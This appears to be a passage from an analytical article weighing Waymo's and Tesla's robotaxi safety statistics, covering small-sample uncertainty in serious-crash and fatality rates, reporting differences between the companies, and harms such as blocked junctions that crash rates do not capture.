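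The smallest reduction, 48 per cent, is in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably hit the taxi, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. Any false braking by Waymo's cars has therefore not been enough, on average, to get them hit from behind more often than human drivers.

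Infobae cites unnamed critics who object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking (AEB). AEB can't explain much of the result, because it roughly halves crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, which are only about a quarter of all crashes, and Waymo's largest reductions are in other kinds of crashes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than those driving models from 2018 to 2021.

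The critics are right that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether taxis like these would reduce injuries on its streets. But the comparison doesn't show that the software drives better than a sober person who is paying attention, and nobody has good figures for how many miles such people drive.

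Empty taxis may also distort the comparison. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An empty car has nobody inside to injure, unlike a human-driven car, which always has at least one person. But a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell as much as injuries did, while pedestrian injuries fell even more.

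The rates also combine many versions of the software, so a recent version could be much worse without changing the overall rate much. The Phoenix figures allow a rough check. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) gives Waymo's rate there as 0.58 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025. The rate up to the following June was 0.56. Those rates imply about 40 injury crashes in the first 68.6 million miles and 12 in the next 23.5 million, which is about 0.5 per million for the later period. The newer versions were no worse on average, although the later period includes the flood and freeway failures.

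### Three serious crashes

The figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes is based on only three Waymo crashes. A cut of 55 crashes, or 94.82 per cent, implies that human drivers would have had about 58 (55 ÷ 0.9482), which leaves three for Waymo. The rates for each city give the same total: one in Phoenix, two in the Bay Area and none elsewhere.

With only three serious crashes, the estimated reduction depends partly on luck. A fleet whose true average was 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer about 2.5 per cent of the time, and one whose true average was 0.62 would have three or more about as often. Any average between those two is compatible with the record, which puts the reduction somewhere between 85 and 99 per cent. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap as large as 3 against 58, but the true reduction could easily be 90 per cent rather than the observed 95.

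Late police reports could also lower Waymo's reduction in serious crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report of a disabling injury or a death, and marks the crash as "unknown" until then. Two late reports would raise the count from three to five and lower the reduction to 91 per cent. Waymo's figures up to December 2025, 35 fewer serious crashes and a 92 per cent reduction, also imply three serious crashes, so Waymo recorded no new ones over the next 100 million miles. Even at the earlier crash rate, there was about a one-in-six chance of this, so it is only slight evidence that the cars have improved.

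Data from single cities are even weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two, on average, over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove there. Average drivers covering that distance would have none about 15 per cent of the time.

Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo publishes no separate rate for them because it hasn't driven far enough. Its 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. Federal reports include at least one. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. The Waymo may not have been to blame, but Kalra and Paddock's test counts deaths regardless of fault, and with one death it requires about 435 million miles.

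At a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Average drivers would cause one death or none over that distance about a fifth of the time. If the motorcyclist's death was the only one, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from a hundredth of the human rate to nearly twice it. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways.

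Serious crashes are indirect evidence about deaths, since a car that avoids most serious crashes should also avoid most fatal ones. This reasoning would be wrong if the software's rare mistakes, such as driving under a trailer at full speed, were deadlier than a person's. There is no sign of this in Waymo's record so far, but three crashes are too few to rule it out.

### Tesla's much shorter record

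Tesla's driverless taxis covered 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026, two-thirds of them in Austin. That is about one mile for every 87 of Waymo's. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that Tesla counts no injuries and no airbag deployments, and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance.

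The gap between zero and 9.1 is strong evidence only if both figures cover the same kinds of crashes, and they may not. Tesla counts an injury only if its car made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo's method includes such crashes. Tesla's estimate for human drivers works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's Austin benchmark of 3.25, which includes crashes that other drivers started. If Tesla's estimate includes them too, Tesla has excluded these crashes from its own count but not from the human one.

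The distance, 3.1 million miles, is also too short to rank the two companies. A fleet with Waymo's overall rate would average about two injury crashes over that distance and would have none about one time in eight. Human drivers in Austin would average only about half a serious crash over the same distance, so the absence of serious crashes doesn't show that the fleet is safer than they are.

Tesla had filed 43 federal reports of robotaxi crashes by the autumn. Dividing these by Tesla's total of 3.1 million miles would overstate its crash rate, because some of the crashes happened with a safety monitor in the car, and the total excludes those miles. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) gives the median speed before these crashes as 1 mph, and none happened on a highway. The service mostly keeps to slow streets in small areas. In September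 one of Tesla's Cybercabs, a two-seat taxi, carried a passenger over a raised concrete edge, across a pavement and off a kerb. Nobody was hurt at 3 mph, but the same misjudgement at 40 mph could injure someone.

Earlier crashes don't appear in Tesla's total either. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports that the company's robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin by January 2026, two of which caused minor injuries. Both of those crashes happened before Tesla began counting driverless miles.

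Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars, while Waymo's normally only advise. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a remote operator driving a robotaxi over a kerb into a metal fence. Tesla includes such crashes in its figures. But if people steered the cars through some of the hardest moments, the record measures the combined performance of the software and the remote staff.

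### Harm without a collision

Waymo's comparison doesn't measure how its cars perform in some of the conditions where trouble seems most likely. The five cities get almost no snow, so both sides of the comparison include little or no driving in snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed roadworks. Waymo suspends service before bad storms, while the human rate includes everyone who drove through them.

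Other failures don't count because the driverless car didn't collide with anything. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus adds nothing to the crash rate unless it hits someone, and neither does one that blocks a junction in a power cut. If two other drivers collide while avoiding a stopped Waymo, without touching it, the comparison leaves that crash out too. Waymo excludes these crashes for consistency, since police reports don't list untouched vehicles for human drivers either. But driverless cars stop in the road when they are confused, so the omission probably favours Waymo. A patient can also die in a delayed ambulance without any crash, and Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, notes that such delays rarely show up in federal crash data.

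According to Infobae, Koopman argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations by playing down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo responds that its fleet constantly encounters difficult situations, and that its crash rate could not be so low if the cars couldn't handle many of them.

Waymo's answer is sound for hazards that often injure people, but not for a rare fault. Suppose a software flaw injures someone once every 100 million miles. Over Waymo's whole record, it would cause two or three crashes among 183 and raise the rate from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles. Nobody would notice that change in the average, even if all the victims were children getting off school buses.

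To find such a fault, investigators need the number of failures per encounter with a particular situation, such as a stopped school bus, and Waymo's public dashboard doesn't give it. Koopman's criticism is therefore a fair reason to publish more than averages. It doesn't undermine the averages themselves, because the several hundred people who avoided injury at junctions matter as much as the drivers stuck behind a stalled taxi.
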